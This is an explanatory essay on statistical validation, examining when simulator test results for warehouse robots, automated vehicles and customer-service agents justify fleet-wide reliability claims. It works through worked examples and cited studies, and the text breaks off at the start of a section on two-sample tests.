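# Does validation in one simulated environment support a claim about a whole deployed fleet?

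## What a fleet-wide validation claim says

Validation is the testing a developer does before release to decide whether a system is fit for use. For practical reasons, developers of robots, self-driving vehicles and AI agents do much of it in simulation, where software models stand in for the road, the warehouse or the user. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 235 studies of driving-system testing in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, note that engineers would need hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate matches that of human drivers, and that a software change can require new evidence. A simulator can repeat rare and dangerous situations cheaply, many at once, without endangering anyone.

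After such a campaign, the developer usually wants to state a result about the product, which is used as many copies in different settings. A *deployment* is one copy of the system in use in its own setting, such as one robot in one warehouse, one software agent in one home or, for a chat model, one conversation context. The *fleet* is all the deployments that a claim is about. A deployment's *environment* is everything outside the tested software that affects the result, including the surroundings, worn wheels, a slow network and the users' habits. The *nominal environment* is the single standard configuration of the simulator in which the developer validates the system.

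To apply a result from the nominal environment to the fleet, the developer must assume that results in the nominal environment equal, or safely bound, results across the fleet. This is the *representativeness assumption*. "Safely bound" covers the case where the nominal environment is harder than anything the fleet meets, so the failure rate measured there is an upper limit for the fleet.

### Two hundred robots and one control delay

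In an invented but ordinary case, a company operates 200 warehouse robots that all run the same control program. Each robot carries shelves to a packing station, and a run fails if the robot hits something on the way. The company's simulator sets the control delay, the time between a sensor reading and the wheels' response, to 60 milliseconds. A robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 12 centimetres in that time. The simulator randomly draws a new starting position and a new order for each run but keeps the delay and all other settings fixed. The program passes all 1,000 runs.

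A clean record does not mean a failure rate of zero. If the program fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of passing all 1,000 is (1 − p)^1000. The larger p is, the less likely the clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If 1,000 independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, using the approximation 3/n for n runs. If the true rate were any higher, 1,000 clean runs would occur less than one time in twenty. The runs must be independent because a simulator that replayed one starting position and one order 1,000 times, with no randomness, would in effect have produced a single run.

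In this calculation, p is the probability of failure in the simulator at 60 milliseconds, so the bound applies only to that environment. The company can tighten the bound by buying more computing time, and a million runs without a failure would lower it to about 0.0003%. But no one would have observed a single deployment. If n counts deployments instead of runs, then n = 0 and the formula excludes no value of p. The fleet's true failure rate depends on delays in 200 real robots, which the campaign never measured.

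### The average robot and every robot

Claims about a fleet come in two kinds, which need different evidence. A *fleet-average claim* is that the mean true failure rate over all deployments, here 200 robots, is under the limit. An *every-deployment claim* is that each robot, or a stated share of the robots, meets the limit individually.

A fleet's average failure rate can be within a limit even when one deployment far exceeds it. Suppose 199 of 200 robots never fail and the last one, on a faulty network, hits something in 40% of its runs. The fleet average is 0.2%, which is within a limit of 0.3%. An insurer who covers the whole fleet may reasonably care about the average, but the people who work beside the last robot need a claim that holds for each deployment. How far the two claims diverge depends on the *between-deployment variance*, meaning how much the true failure rate differs from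 one deployment to another. At zero variance they coincide.

*Fidelity*, which is how closely a simulator reproduces the result from one particular real environment, is separate from both claims. Lambertenghi and colleagues use the word a little more broadly, for how accurately a model represents selected properties of the system it copies. They describe two ways a poor copy can make a test verdict wrong. A simulator more benign than reality creates false confidence, because failures that happen on the real system don't appear in simulation. A harsher one creates false alarms. The second kind of error can be large. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of robot hands, cites a control policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm.

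Even a perfectly faithful simulation of one environment would not settle whether a claim holds for the whole fleet. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin as typically belonging to one particular physical asset or process, with makers who work to keep the two synchronised. An excellent twin of one robot in one warehouse gives an excellent forecast for that robot. Whether the forecast holds for the other 199 depends on how they differ from that robot, which a better twin would not change.

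For the warehouse company, the claims and the evidence line up as follows.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the 1,000 clean runs provide |
|---|---|---|
| In the simulator at 60 ms, the program fails in under 0.3% of runs | Independent runs at 60 ms | Enough, at 95% confidence |
| A real robot with a 60 ms delay fails in under 0.3% of runs | The same, plus evidence of fidelity | Nothing on fidelity |
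| The 200 robots fail in under 0.3% of runs on average | Evidence on the environments, or the failures, across the fleet | Nothing on any robot |
| Each of the 200 robots fails in under 0.3% of its runs | Evidence that also covers the worst-placed robots | Nothing on any robot |

### How the assumption enters unstated

Compare two sentences that the company might put in a report.

- "The system completes at least 99.7% of runs without a collision (95% confidence)."
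- "In our simulator, at a control delay of 60 ms, the control program completes at least 99.7% of runs without a collision (95% confidence)."

Both sentences rest on the same 1,000 runs, but only the longer one follows from them. The subject of the shorter one is now "the system", which readers will naturally take to mean every copy in use. Cutting a phrase introduced the representativeness assumption without anyone having to write it down or even think of it.

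*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives a fully worked example of the conditioned kind of claim. The paper studies software that learns to land an aircraft-like vehicle in a simulator. A landing counts as safe only if it meets limits on position, vertical speed, horizontal speed and pitch angle, with both landing legs in contact. Wind, sensor noise, starting altitude and similar conditions vary from run to run. In the paper's notation, ζ is one such operating condition, G is the probability distribution from which ζ is drawn, and p(ζ) is the chance of a safe landing under that condition. The controller's capability is the average of p(ζ) over G, so it depends on G. The warehouse test is an extreme case in which G puts all its weight on a single delay of 60 milliseconds, and the average is the success rate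 at that delay.

They use a different statistical method from the bound above but reach essentially the same conclusion. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and update it after each run to get the probability that the true success rate is at least 95%. They point out that 200 safe landings out of 200 justify much more confidence than 10 out of 10, even though the observed success rate is the same. With no failures in n runs, the probability is 1 − 0.95^(n+1), which is 43% after 10 landings and above 99.99% after 200. The same method applied to the 1,000 warehouse runs gives a 95% probability that the failure rate at 60 milliseconds is under 0.3%.

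Jiang and Yang approve a controller when this probability reaches 95%, reject it at 5% or below, and otherwise keep testing, with a minimum of 30 runs and a maximum of 100. They applied the rule to twelve controllers saved at different stages of training, and rejected nine, left two undecided and approved one, after 74 runs. One of the undecided controllers had landed safely in about 95.7% of runs. A developer who only compared that rate with the 95% requirement would have approved it, although the probability that it truly met the requirement was 57%.

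Their wording of the result is more useful for the fleet question. They warn against treating approval as a property of the controller that holds wherever it flies, and they describe their assessment as "conditioned on the assumed validation distribution". A buyer who reads that knows to ask whether G resembles the conditions at their own airfields.

Jiang and Yang do not try to answer that question. They chose G themselves, for a simplified two-dimensional simulator, and their experiments include no real landings. Stating the assumption makes it easier to check, but it remains unchecked. Capability in their sense is also an average, so even a perfect G would support only a claim about the fleet's average. A controller that always lands safely in calm air and always crashes in a strong crosswind has a capability above 95% if strong crosswinds make up less than 5% of G, but it would crash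 more often at a windy airfield. Even careful writers can easily leave out the dependence on G. Elsewhere in the paper, Jiang and Yang call capability "the inherent deployment reliability of the policy", without mentioning the distribution.

### Whether anyone tests the assumption

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published audit of how many validation studies test whether their nominal environment represents the fleet, so evidence that developers almost never test this is limited.

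The review by Lambertenghi and colleagues comes closest. They screened 4,195 publications on automated driving and kept 235 that measure the gap between simulation and reality or try to reduce it. Of these 235, 56 only measure the gap, 103 only try to reduce it, and 76 do both. Some procedure for measurement or validation is reported in 94% of the 235. The coding scheme covers the part of the simulation, the method, the metrics, the equipment and the origin of the test scenarios, among other things. It has no field for whether the simulated configuration represents a population of vehicles, so the review cannot show how many of the studies examined that.

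Some of them probably did so in part. Fifty of the studies concern the realism of surrounding traffic. In one that the review describes, Langer and colleagues calibrated a simulation of urban traffic against real traffic data. This is evidence about the traffic a vehicle will meet, which is one part of its environment, but not about differences in brakes, sensors or delays among the vehicles themselves.

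Another survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), offers an indirect count. It covers robots that use a single model to see, read instructions and move, and 15 of the 17 safety benchmarks it summarizes run only in simulation. Li and colleagues warn that safety guarantees from simulation do not automatically carry over to real robots, and they name sensor noise, mechanical wear, communication latency and actuator uncertainty as sources of failure that benchmarks omit or model badly. Wear and latency vary from robot to robot. Their discussion of fleets, however, concerns failures that spread from one robot to another and errors that robots share because they run the same model, which are separate problems from whether the test conditions match the fleet's.

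Li and colleagues also report that the standard configuration of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, misled people. LIBERO reuses the same configurations for training and evaluation with barely perceptible changes, and they say scores above 90% often reflect memorised scenes. Its successor, LIBERO-PRO, changes the objects, goals, layouts and tasks for that reason.

Testing on real hardware is more common in some fields than in others. Abuelsamen found that 89 of 113 papers on dexterous robot hands report an experiment on a real robot, though 19 of those 89 don't report how many trials they ran. Among the 39 papers that give a count of real trials per task or condition, the median is 15, and 15 trials without a failure would leave a 95% upper bound of about 18% on the failure rate. In a narrower field, *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025) classifies 41 of 79 studies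 as simulation only, 18 as physical only and 20 as both. These figures cover how often researchers test on real hardware and how many trials they run, but not how many separate robots or sites they test, and a laboratory can run 500 trials on one robot.

Two more surveys acknowledge the problem in principle. Wang and colleagues write that when a learned world model serves as the test environment, the value of the evidence depends partly on whether the simulated conditions cover the relevant operating domain. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety results by what they support and what they leave unproven. Its directions for future research include better evidence on the move from simulation to reality and revalidation that accounts for the robot's body. Researchers do not usually propose as future work what their field already does routinely,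 so this counts a little in favour of "rarely tested", though it is still an impression and no substitute for a count.

This conclusion is tentative because Lambertenghi and colleagues left out industrial reports and work without verifiable peer review. The companies that own fleets are best placed to compare a simulator's settings with logs from vehicles in service, and they may do so without publishing the results. To settle the matter, an audit would have to record for each study which fleet the claim covers, how many of its deployments anyone measured, and whether those measurements were used to choose or check the nominal environment.

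## When the step from one environment to the fleet is valid

A simulated result can miss the fleet's true failure rate because the simulator copies its nominal environment badly, or because the nominal environment is unlike the rest of the fleet. Some notation keeps the two apart. Let p(e) be the real failure rate in environment e, let e₀ be the nominal environment, and let s(e₀) be the failure rate in the simulator at its nominal settings. Let p̄ be the mean of p over the fleet. The total error is then

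s(e₀) − p̄ = [s(e₀) − p(e₀)] + [p(e₀) − p̄]

The first bracket is the fidelity error and the second is the representativeness error. The equation always holds because p(e₀) cancels out, but the two errors require different evidence. A developer can measure the fidelity error by running the same tests in the simulator and in one matching real environment. The representativeness error contains no simulated quantity, so even a perfect simulator would not change it.

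Tests on real roads can have a representativeness error too. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a car tested in light traffic could drive many miles without its safety driver intervening and still be unsafe in congestion. That test uses no simulator, so the fidelity error is zero and the whole error is in the second bracket.

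The two errors can also cancel. Suppose the simulator gives a failure rate of 2%, the real rate in the nominal environment is 0.5%, and the fleet mean is 2%. The forecast for the fleet is correct, although the simulator overstates failures fourfold and the nominal environment is four times safer than the fleet. If the company then repairs the simulator, its figure falls to 0.5% and the forecast gets worse. (A developer who has results from use can estimate the two errors separately, as a later section explains.)

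For an every-deployment claim, the second bracket becomes p(e₀) − p(eᵢ), where eᵢ is the environment of deployment i.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, address both errors. They define a robot's real performance as its mean over a distribution of environments, which is the same quantity as p̄. They address fidelity by using paired real and simulated runs to correct the simulator's bias. Their proof also requires the tested environments to be independent random draws from the distribution that the claim is about, which addresses representativeness.

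Software agents that deal with people are subject to the same two errors. τ-Bench tests an agent on requests from retail customers, such as changing an order, with a language model playing the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent and tasks the same but had human participants play the customer. They picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from 0% to 100% success with simulated customers, so the simulated average was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks. The success rate was 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

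A developer who treated speakers of Standard American English as the nominal users would see a fidelity error of about half a percentage point and have no warning of the 11-point gap between the two groups. The half-point figure also understates the simulation's error, because errors in opposite directions cancelled. Within a difficulty level, the simulated and real success rates for this group differed by 11.7 points on average. Some of that difference is probably noise from the sorting, since an agent can fail a task five times out of five and still have a true success rate well above zero.

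The 45.2% figure is also not the mean of any real fleet, because the researchers set the mix of dialects and ages themselves. Among participants aged 18 to 34, Seshadri and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between countries when they added India, Kenya and Nigeria. But changing only the model that played the customer moved the same agent's success rate between 67.0% and 75.9% across all 115 retail tasks. A larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), compared 451 real users with 31 simulated ones and describes the simulated users as an "easy mode" that inflates success, a dangerous error because it makes agents look more reliable than they are.

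### Conditions that make the step valid

Suppose the simulator is perfect, so that only representativeness is in question. The result at e₀ then carries over to the fleet under any of these conditions:

- The failure rate does not depend on anything that varies across the fleet. Every deployment then has the rate p(e₀), and both the fleet-average claim and the every-deployment claim follow.
- The failure rate is a linear function of the factors that vary, and e₀ sits at their mean. This supports the fleet-average claim only.
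- The nominal environment is the worst in the fleet. Then p(e₀) is an upper limit for every deployment, and so for the average as well.

The colour of the warehouse floor plausibly meets the first condition if the robots navigate by laser. It would no longer do so if the company switched to cameras, because whether a factor matters depends on the program as well as the factor. A factor that matters only slightly can still give a useful bound, as discussed in the section on varying the simulator.

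The linear condition works because the mean of a + b·x is a + b times the mean of x. With several factors, "linear" also rules out interactions. For example, a heavy load might make a long delay more dangerous, and the robots with the longest delays might carry the heaviest loads. A simulator that sets both load and delay to their means will then understate the fleet's failure rate, because it omits the correlation between them.

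Linearity is also an odd assumption for rare failures. Suppose the delays in a fleet run from 20 to 100 milliseconds and the true failure rate at 60 milliseconds is 0.3%. A straight line through that point cannot go below zero at 20 milliseconds, so it cannot rise above 0.6% at 100. Assuming linearity here in effect assumes that no robot in the fleet is dangerous. In practice, failure rates tend to stay near zero while there is margin to spare and then climb steeply once it runs out.

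### Two fleets with the nominal value at the mean

Engineers often set a simulator to the mean of each factor. The size of the resulting error depends on the shape of p between the mean and the extremes found in the fleet.

Take a fleet of delivery vehicles braking from 20 metres per second. Braking distance is v²/(2gμ), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between tyre and road, so the distance varies as 1/μ. At the nominal friction of 0.7 it is 29.1 metres. Across the fleet, friction has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation σ of 0.14. For a smooth function f of a factor with mean m, a second-order expansion gives

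mean of f ≈ f(m) + ½ f″(m) σ²

where f″, the second derivative, measures how sharply the curve bends at m. For f = 1/μ the correction is σ²/m³. As a fraction of the nominal value 1/m, that is

σ²/m² = (0.14/0.7)² = 0.04

The average braking distance is 30.3 metres, about 4% above the nominal value. It is longer because the curve bends upwards, so slippery roads add more distance than grippy ones save. If the curve bent downwards, the nominal value would overstate the average, so it would be a safe bound for a claim about the fleet average.

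An error of 4% is small enough for most purposes, and a developer who knows σ can correct for it. But an individual vehicle whose friction is two standard deviations below the mean, at 0.42, needs 48.5 metres to stop, two-thirds more than the nominal distance.

The warehouse fleet is much worse. Suppose the 200 robots' control delays are normally distributed, with a mean of 60 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 20. A robot with a 100-millisecond delay travels 20 centimetres before its wheels respond, which is all the clearance this warehouse allows. Robots fail on every run if their delay is longer than that, and otherwise never fail.

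A robot fails every time if its delay exceeds the threshold, which is two standard deviations above the fleet's mean. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of robots lie beyond that point, so a fleet of 200 has four to five of them on average, and the chance that it has none is about 1%. The simulator is perfect by assumption, the nominal delay is exactly the fleet's mean, and the 1,000 clean runs put the failure rate at that delay below 0.3%, but the fleet's average failure rate is 2.3%.

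The second-order correction doesn't help here. The failure rate is flat at zero around 60 milliseconds, so its second derivative there is zero, and the correction is ½ × 0 × 20² = 0. Higher-order terms are also zero. An expansion uses only the shape of the curve at the nominal point, so one taken at 60 milliseconds misses the sharp rise in failures at 100.

A sudden jump from no failures to certain failure is a simplification, but a smoother curve gives much the same result. If the chance of failure rises along a logistic (S-shaped) curve, from 0.03% at 60 milliseconds to 12% at 90 and 50% at 100, the program still has about a 70% chance of passing all 1,000 nominal runs. The second-order estimate of the fleet's average failure rate would be 0.3%, but the true average would be about 3.4%.

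### When the control program changes

Both errors depend on the software under test as well as on the environment, so evidence gathered for one version of the software may not apply to an updated version. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, made this argument about simulators. They use "policy" for the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's actions.

Suppose a developer has validated a simulator for policy π, so that the simulated and real accident probabilities differ by less than, say, one in a billion. The developer then replaces π with a new policy π′. With a probability of one in a hundred million, π′ does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. Because π never confused drivers in this way, the simulator could pass validation for π without modeling that confusion. It can therefore be accurate for π but miss an accident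 rate for π′ that is ten times the error permitted in validation.

This reasoning is sound, and it proves that fidelity for one policy does not guarantee fidelity for another. It does not show how often fidelity is lost. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call such an omission "even rather likely" but offer no data, and their conclusion that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy is stronger than the example supports. They were also arguing for their own alternative, a formal set of driving rules.

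A policy determines which situations a system gets into. A new policy can therefore reach situations that the old one never did, and the simulator can be wrong about these without anyone having noticed. For this reason, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) defines one strong form of fidelity over the trajectories that a given policy produces, whereas a conventional measure would use accuracy on a fixed dataset. In a simulator built from recorded drives, for example, once a policy steers away from the recorded path, the simulator has to generate images that no camera took. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which describes a simulator of this type, measures the realism of its video at increasing distances from the recorded path.

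Evidence from real deployments is scarcer. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, studied Amazon's simulator for ordering stock, which replays past demand, prices and delivery times and computes what an ordering policy would have done. They used a year-long randomised trial of about 20,000 products, in which some products stayed on the old policy while others moved to a new one, and simulated the new policy for all of them. The simulated values matched reality better for products the new policy had managed than for those still under the old one, and they conclude that "measured fidelity is policy-conditional".

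This looks like confirmation, but the comparison does not isolate fidelity. For products on the old policy, it sets the new policy in simulation against the old policy in reality, and that gap has two parts:

simulated new − real old = (simulated new − real new) + (real new − real old)

Only the first part is simulator error. The second is the effect of changing the policy, which would remain even with a perfect simulator. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the divergence comes from the policy change. A proper test would simulate each policy and compare the simulated results with that policy's real results.

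The rest of their paper is more encouraging about simulation. They trained one forecasting model on simulations of the new policy and another on real data from earlier policies, then used both to predict how much stock would arrive at warehouses under the new policy. Although the simulations were imperfect, the model trained on them had the lower error in both deployments they studied, by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points in one and 12.5 to 18.7 in the other.

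Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) provide the proper test with robot arms in *SimFoundry*. They built simulated copies of real scenes from video and ran up to five policies on each of seven tasks, in both the copy and the real scene. The success rates for two of the tasks show how much the simulation's fidelity can vary between policies in the same scene.

| Policy | Cup in Bowl, real | Cup in Bowl, simulated | Serve Fruits, real | Serve Fruits, simulated |
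|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 88% | 56% | 0% | 4% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 92% | 72% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 68% | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92% | 92% | 40% | 32% |
| DreamZero | 100% | 92% | 8% | 12% |

In the cup task, the simulated success rate matches the real one for GR00T N1.7 but is 32 points too low for π0. A developer who had validated the simulator only on GR00T N1.7 would have had no reason to expect that error. In the fruit task, the simulator overestimates some policies and underestimates others. The real success rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 trials each, so gaps of 4 or 8 points may well be chance, but a 32-point gap is hard to explain that way. In a third task, stacking dishes, π0 and π0.5 succeeded every time in reality but only 34% and 64% of the time in simulation.

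The simulator was much better at ranking the policies. Across the seven tasks, the correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.911. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a learned simulator, where simulated scores were slightly higher than real ones but strong policies still scored above weak ones. This helps a developer choose between two candidate policies. It does not help much with a claim about a fleet's failure rate, because a simulator could rank every policy correctly and still be wrong about whether any of them fails in under 0.3% of runs.

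Rankings are not always reliable either. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with real runs of five policies on nine tabletop tasks, while varying the lighting, layout, instructions or objects. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation, the simulators averaged 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. One scored 1.0 when the instructions varied and 0.0 when the visual conditions did. The researchers then trained the policies a little further on data from the best simulator. This change to the policies raised that simulator's average from 0.70 to 0.88, although the simulator itself stayed the same. With five policies and five real runs per condition, these figures are rough, but they are consistent with the cup task result.

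So the 2017 argument holds, at least for robot arms, and in a stronger form than its one-in-a-hundred-million example suggests. A company that replaces its control program needs new evidence of fidelity for the new version. Its measurements of the fleet's delays remain useful as long as the program does not affect those delays.

### Which differences must be known

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they apply the result of a trial in one city to patients in another. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) developed a theory of when this is valid. They define transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects from an experimental study to a new population in which researchers can only collect observational data.

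In their first example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles has measured a treatment's effect in every age group, and New York's population is older. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the New York effect is the Los Angeles effect for each age group, weighted by New York's age distribution:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here do(x) means the experimenter sets the treatment to x, y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the asterisk marks the new population.

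For the warehouse, x is the control program, y is a collision and z is the control delay. Using the formula, the company finds the collision rate at each delay and weights it by the share of robots with that delay. With the sharp threshold at 100 milliseconds, this gives 0.977 × 0 + 0.023 × 1 = 2.3%, which is correct. The 1,000 runs at 60 milliseconds supply one term of the sum. The company still needs runs at other delays for the remaining terms and measurements from the fleet for the weights.

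The formula is valid only if robots with the same delay have the same collision rate wherever they work. Pearl and Bareinboim show such assumptions in a *selection diagram*, a diagram of causes and effects with an extra marker pointing at each mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving out a marker means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. In the warehouse diagram, a marker points at delay. If the floors also differ in slipperiness, another marker points at friction, and weighting by delay alone then gives the right answer only if friction doesn't affect collisions.

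*Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) describes the procedure. The analyst draws one causal diagram that is valid for both populations and adds a node for the difference between them. The analyst also includes every cause of the outcome whose distribution differs, and every path from the new node to the outcome that subject knowledge cannot rule out. The result carries over if the measured factors block all of those paths. An analyst who follows this procedure but knows little about the fleet will therefore have to draw many paths and will be unable to justify carrying the result over. In the extreme case, where every mechanism might differ, the experiment in the first population supports no conclusion about the second.

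Adjusting for a stand-in instead of the real cause can introduce error. Pearl and Bareinboim give an example in which age is replaced by language proficiency, which rises with age but has no effect on the treatment's outcome. If New Yorkers learn the language younger but the two cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment, and reweighting by proficiency would make it wrong. If the age distributions differ, adjustment may be necessary. The proficiency data look the same in both cases, so choosing between them requires knowing why proficiency differs. A warehouse company that logs its robots' age instead of their delays has the same problem, because old robots may have long delays at the test site and short ones at a site that has replaced its network.

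In another of their examples, the treatment itself changes a factor, so the weights must describe the new population under the new treatment. If a new control program drives faster and crowds the aisles, the congestion logged under the old program gives the wrong weights. The transport problem overlaps with the policy-change problem here, because a new program can change the environments the fleet operates in.

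The analyst still has to judge where the settings differ, and Pearl and Bareinboim say plainly that their method assumes an analyst who has that knowledge. They suggest that people seldom write it down because researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Their general results allow any factor to modify any effect. Engineers mostly rely on stronger assumptions, such as that certain factors do not interact or that an effect runs in only one direction, and Pearl and Bareinboim note that an analyst willing to make such assumptions can carry results over in more cases.

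### Conservative settings and restricted use

Validation in one simulated environment can support a claim about the whole fleet if the nominal values are deliberately harsh, or if the company allows the product to operate only in conditions like the tested ones. Engineers who rely on either justification need to show that it holds.

Testing with harsh values relies on the worst-case condition. The company might set the simulated delay to 120 milliseconds instead of 60, but it must then show that no robot in the fleet exceeds 120. Although that value is three standard deviations above the mean, there is still a 24% chance that at least one of 200 robots exceeds it if their delays are normally distributed. Wear and network changes can also alter a robot's delay after release.

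The company must also show that the failure rate never falls as the delay rises. Suppose the program contains a safety timer that halts the robot whenever the delay passes 110 milliseconds. A test at 120 would then produce no collisions, even if a robot at 105 collided on every run. Some factors, such as floor friction, have no single worst value. A slippery floor lengthens a robot's stopping distance, but a grippy one can tip the tall shelf the robot carries. When several factors vary, the company has to find the worst combination, which may not include the worst value of each factor.

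The simulator must also be accurate at the harsh setting. Comparing it with a real robot at 60 milliseconds does not show that it is accurate at 120 milliseconds, where the robot overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. If all of these conditions are met, passing the harsh test supports even a claim about every deployment, so the method is strong where it is available. However, a program may fail the test even though it would have been safe on every robot in the fleet.

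A company can restrict how its robots are used to bring the fleet closer to the test conditions. If each robot measures its own delay and stops when the delay exceeds 80 milliseconds, the claim has to cover only robots operating within that limit. The company must show that the limit applies to the factors that matter, that the robots detect a breach reliably, and that stopping is itself safe. An instruction in the manual is not enough if customers can ignore it. The company must also support the claim across the remaining range, because test runs at 60 milliseconds don't support a claim about a robot at 79 unless one of the conditions above holds.

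A delay limit of 80 milliseconds would also idle about 32 of the 200 robots. A limit of 100 would idle only the four or five dangerous ones, but a company can set that limit only if it already knows the delay at which failures begin, which it cannot learn from a test at a single delay. For some products, no acceptable restriction exists. A retailer, for example, can hardly limit its chat agent to customers who speak Standard American English.

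## Comparing the nominal environment with the fleet's environments

A company can check part of the representativeness assumption without running new trials. If it has records of the environments its deployments work in, it can see where the nominal environment falls among them.

The warehouse company would start by listing every factor that could change whether a robot hits something, such as control delay, load, floor friction, wheel wear and crowding in the aisles. Every later step would miss any factor left off this list. The company would then pick robots at random from the register of all 200, measure every listed factor on each one, and check where the simulator's settings fall among the measurements. The selection has to be random because the robots that are easiest to measure, such as those at the site nearest the engineers, may also have the best floors and networks.

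The simplest way to locate a setting is by percentile. If 20 of 40 sampled robots have a delay below 60 milliseconds, the nominal delay is at the sample's 50th percentile. With only 40 robots, its true percentile in the fleet could be anywhere from about the 35th to the 65th. (A later section works out how many deployments a company must sample.)

A simulator's settings can each be typical of the fleet even when their combination is rare. Suppose the fleet's delays have a mean of 60 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 20, and its loads have a mean of 300 kilograms and a standard deviation of 100. Delay and load have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the busiest sites have both the heaviest shelves and the most crowded networks. A simulator set to 80 milliseconds and 200 kilograms is at about the 84th percentile for delay and the 16th for load. Neither value is unusual by itself,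 but hardly any robot with a slow network carries a light load.

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a point is from the fleet's mean, in standard deviations, after allowing for correlations. For two factors with correlation ρ, where z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations from each mean,

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²) = (1 + 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 10

so d is about 3.2. If the factors are jointly normal, only 0.7% of robots are that far out, which is one or two in the whole fleet. A setting of 80 milliseconds and 400 kilograms has a distance of about 1.1, and more than half the robots are further out than that.

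The distance can also be misleading. If half the robots have a delay of 40 milliseconds and half have 80, a nominal delay of 60 has a distance of zero, even though every robot's delay differs from it by 20 milliseconds. A plot of the measurements would show the two groups.

### Why a central position is not enough

The earlier warehouse fleet failed on 2.3% of runs even though its nominal delay was at the 50th percentile, with a distance of zero. If the standard deviation of its delays were 5 milliseconds instead of 20, the percentile and distance would not change, but the 100-millisecond threshold would be eight standard deviations away and practically no robot would fail.

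The nominal environment's position within the fleet's range also doesn't show how each factor affects results. An unusual floor colour in the simulator would not matter to laser-guided robots, and validating with a delay longer than any in the fleet may give better evidence than validating with a mid-range delay.

The measurements are still useful because they can show that the nominal environment is far outside the fleet's range, which would mean that the test covered no robot the company has sold. They also show how much the fleet varies, although a small sample can easily miss a rare and dangerous group. If four of the 200 robots have delays above 100 milliseconds, a random sample of 40 misses all four about 41% of the time.

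### Deployments that don't report

Most companies would take these measurements from telemetry, the data that machines send back automatically. In the warehouse, the robots upload their logs over the same network that causes the long delays. Suppose robots with delays above 90 milliseconds can't upload their logs. About 13 of the 200 robots would then be missing from the data, including every robot that fails. The mean delay in the remaining logs would be 57 milliseconds instead of 60, and the standard deviation would be 17.6 instead of 20, so an engineer would see nothing odd.

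Differences in reporting can also distort comparisons between fleets. Streetsblog USA's *Fed AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety* (2022) says Teslas accounted for 273 of the reported US collisions involving driver-assistance systems, or 69.6%. Teslas send crash data automatically, while some other makers rely on customers' claims, so faster reporting may explain part of that share. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also did not know what share of the equipped cars were Teslas or how far their owners drove them.

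Crash investigations have similar gaps. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) closes an investigation that covered 2,031,220 Teslas. Investigators analysed 956 crashes and set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The document gives one total for all four reasons, so the number excluded for insufficient data is unknown. Of the other 467 crashes, 145 involved cars leaving the road in low traction, such as on wet surfaces. These crashes are a strong reason to include road friction in the list of factors for this fleet, but they don't show how much of the fleet's driving takes place on slippery roads. Measuring that would require records from cars that did not crash.

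Statistical methods can correct for missing deployments under strict conditions. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, study the problem for consumer surveys in which some invited people never answer. For its warehouse robots, the company would need a complete register and a record of which ones reported. Among robots with the same site, age and model, those that report must not differ systematically from those that don't, and every kind of robot must have some chance of reporting.

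In simulations that met these conditions, the corrected average was off by less than 0.03, provided that at least one of the method's two statistical models was right. When the chance of answering depended on the missing answer, the error was about 0.233, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time. Robots that are silent because of their long delays create this problem, and the company can solve it only by sending someone to measure a random sample of the silent robots.

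### When the simulator generates many environments

For each run, many simulators draw a new environment with its own road surface, traffic and delays. The company can then compare a set of simulated environments with a set of real ones. A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

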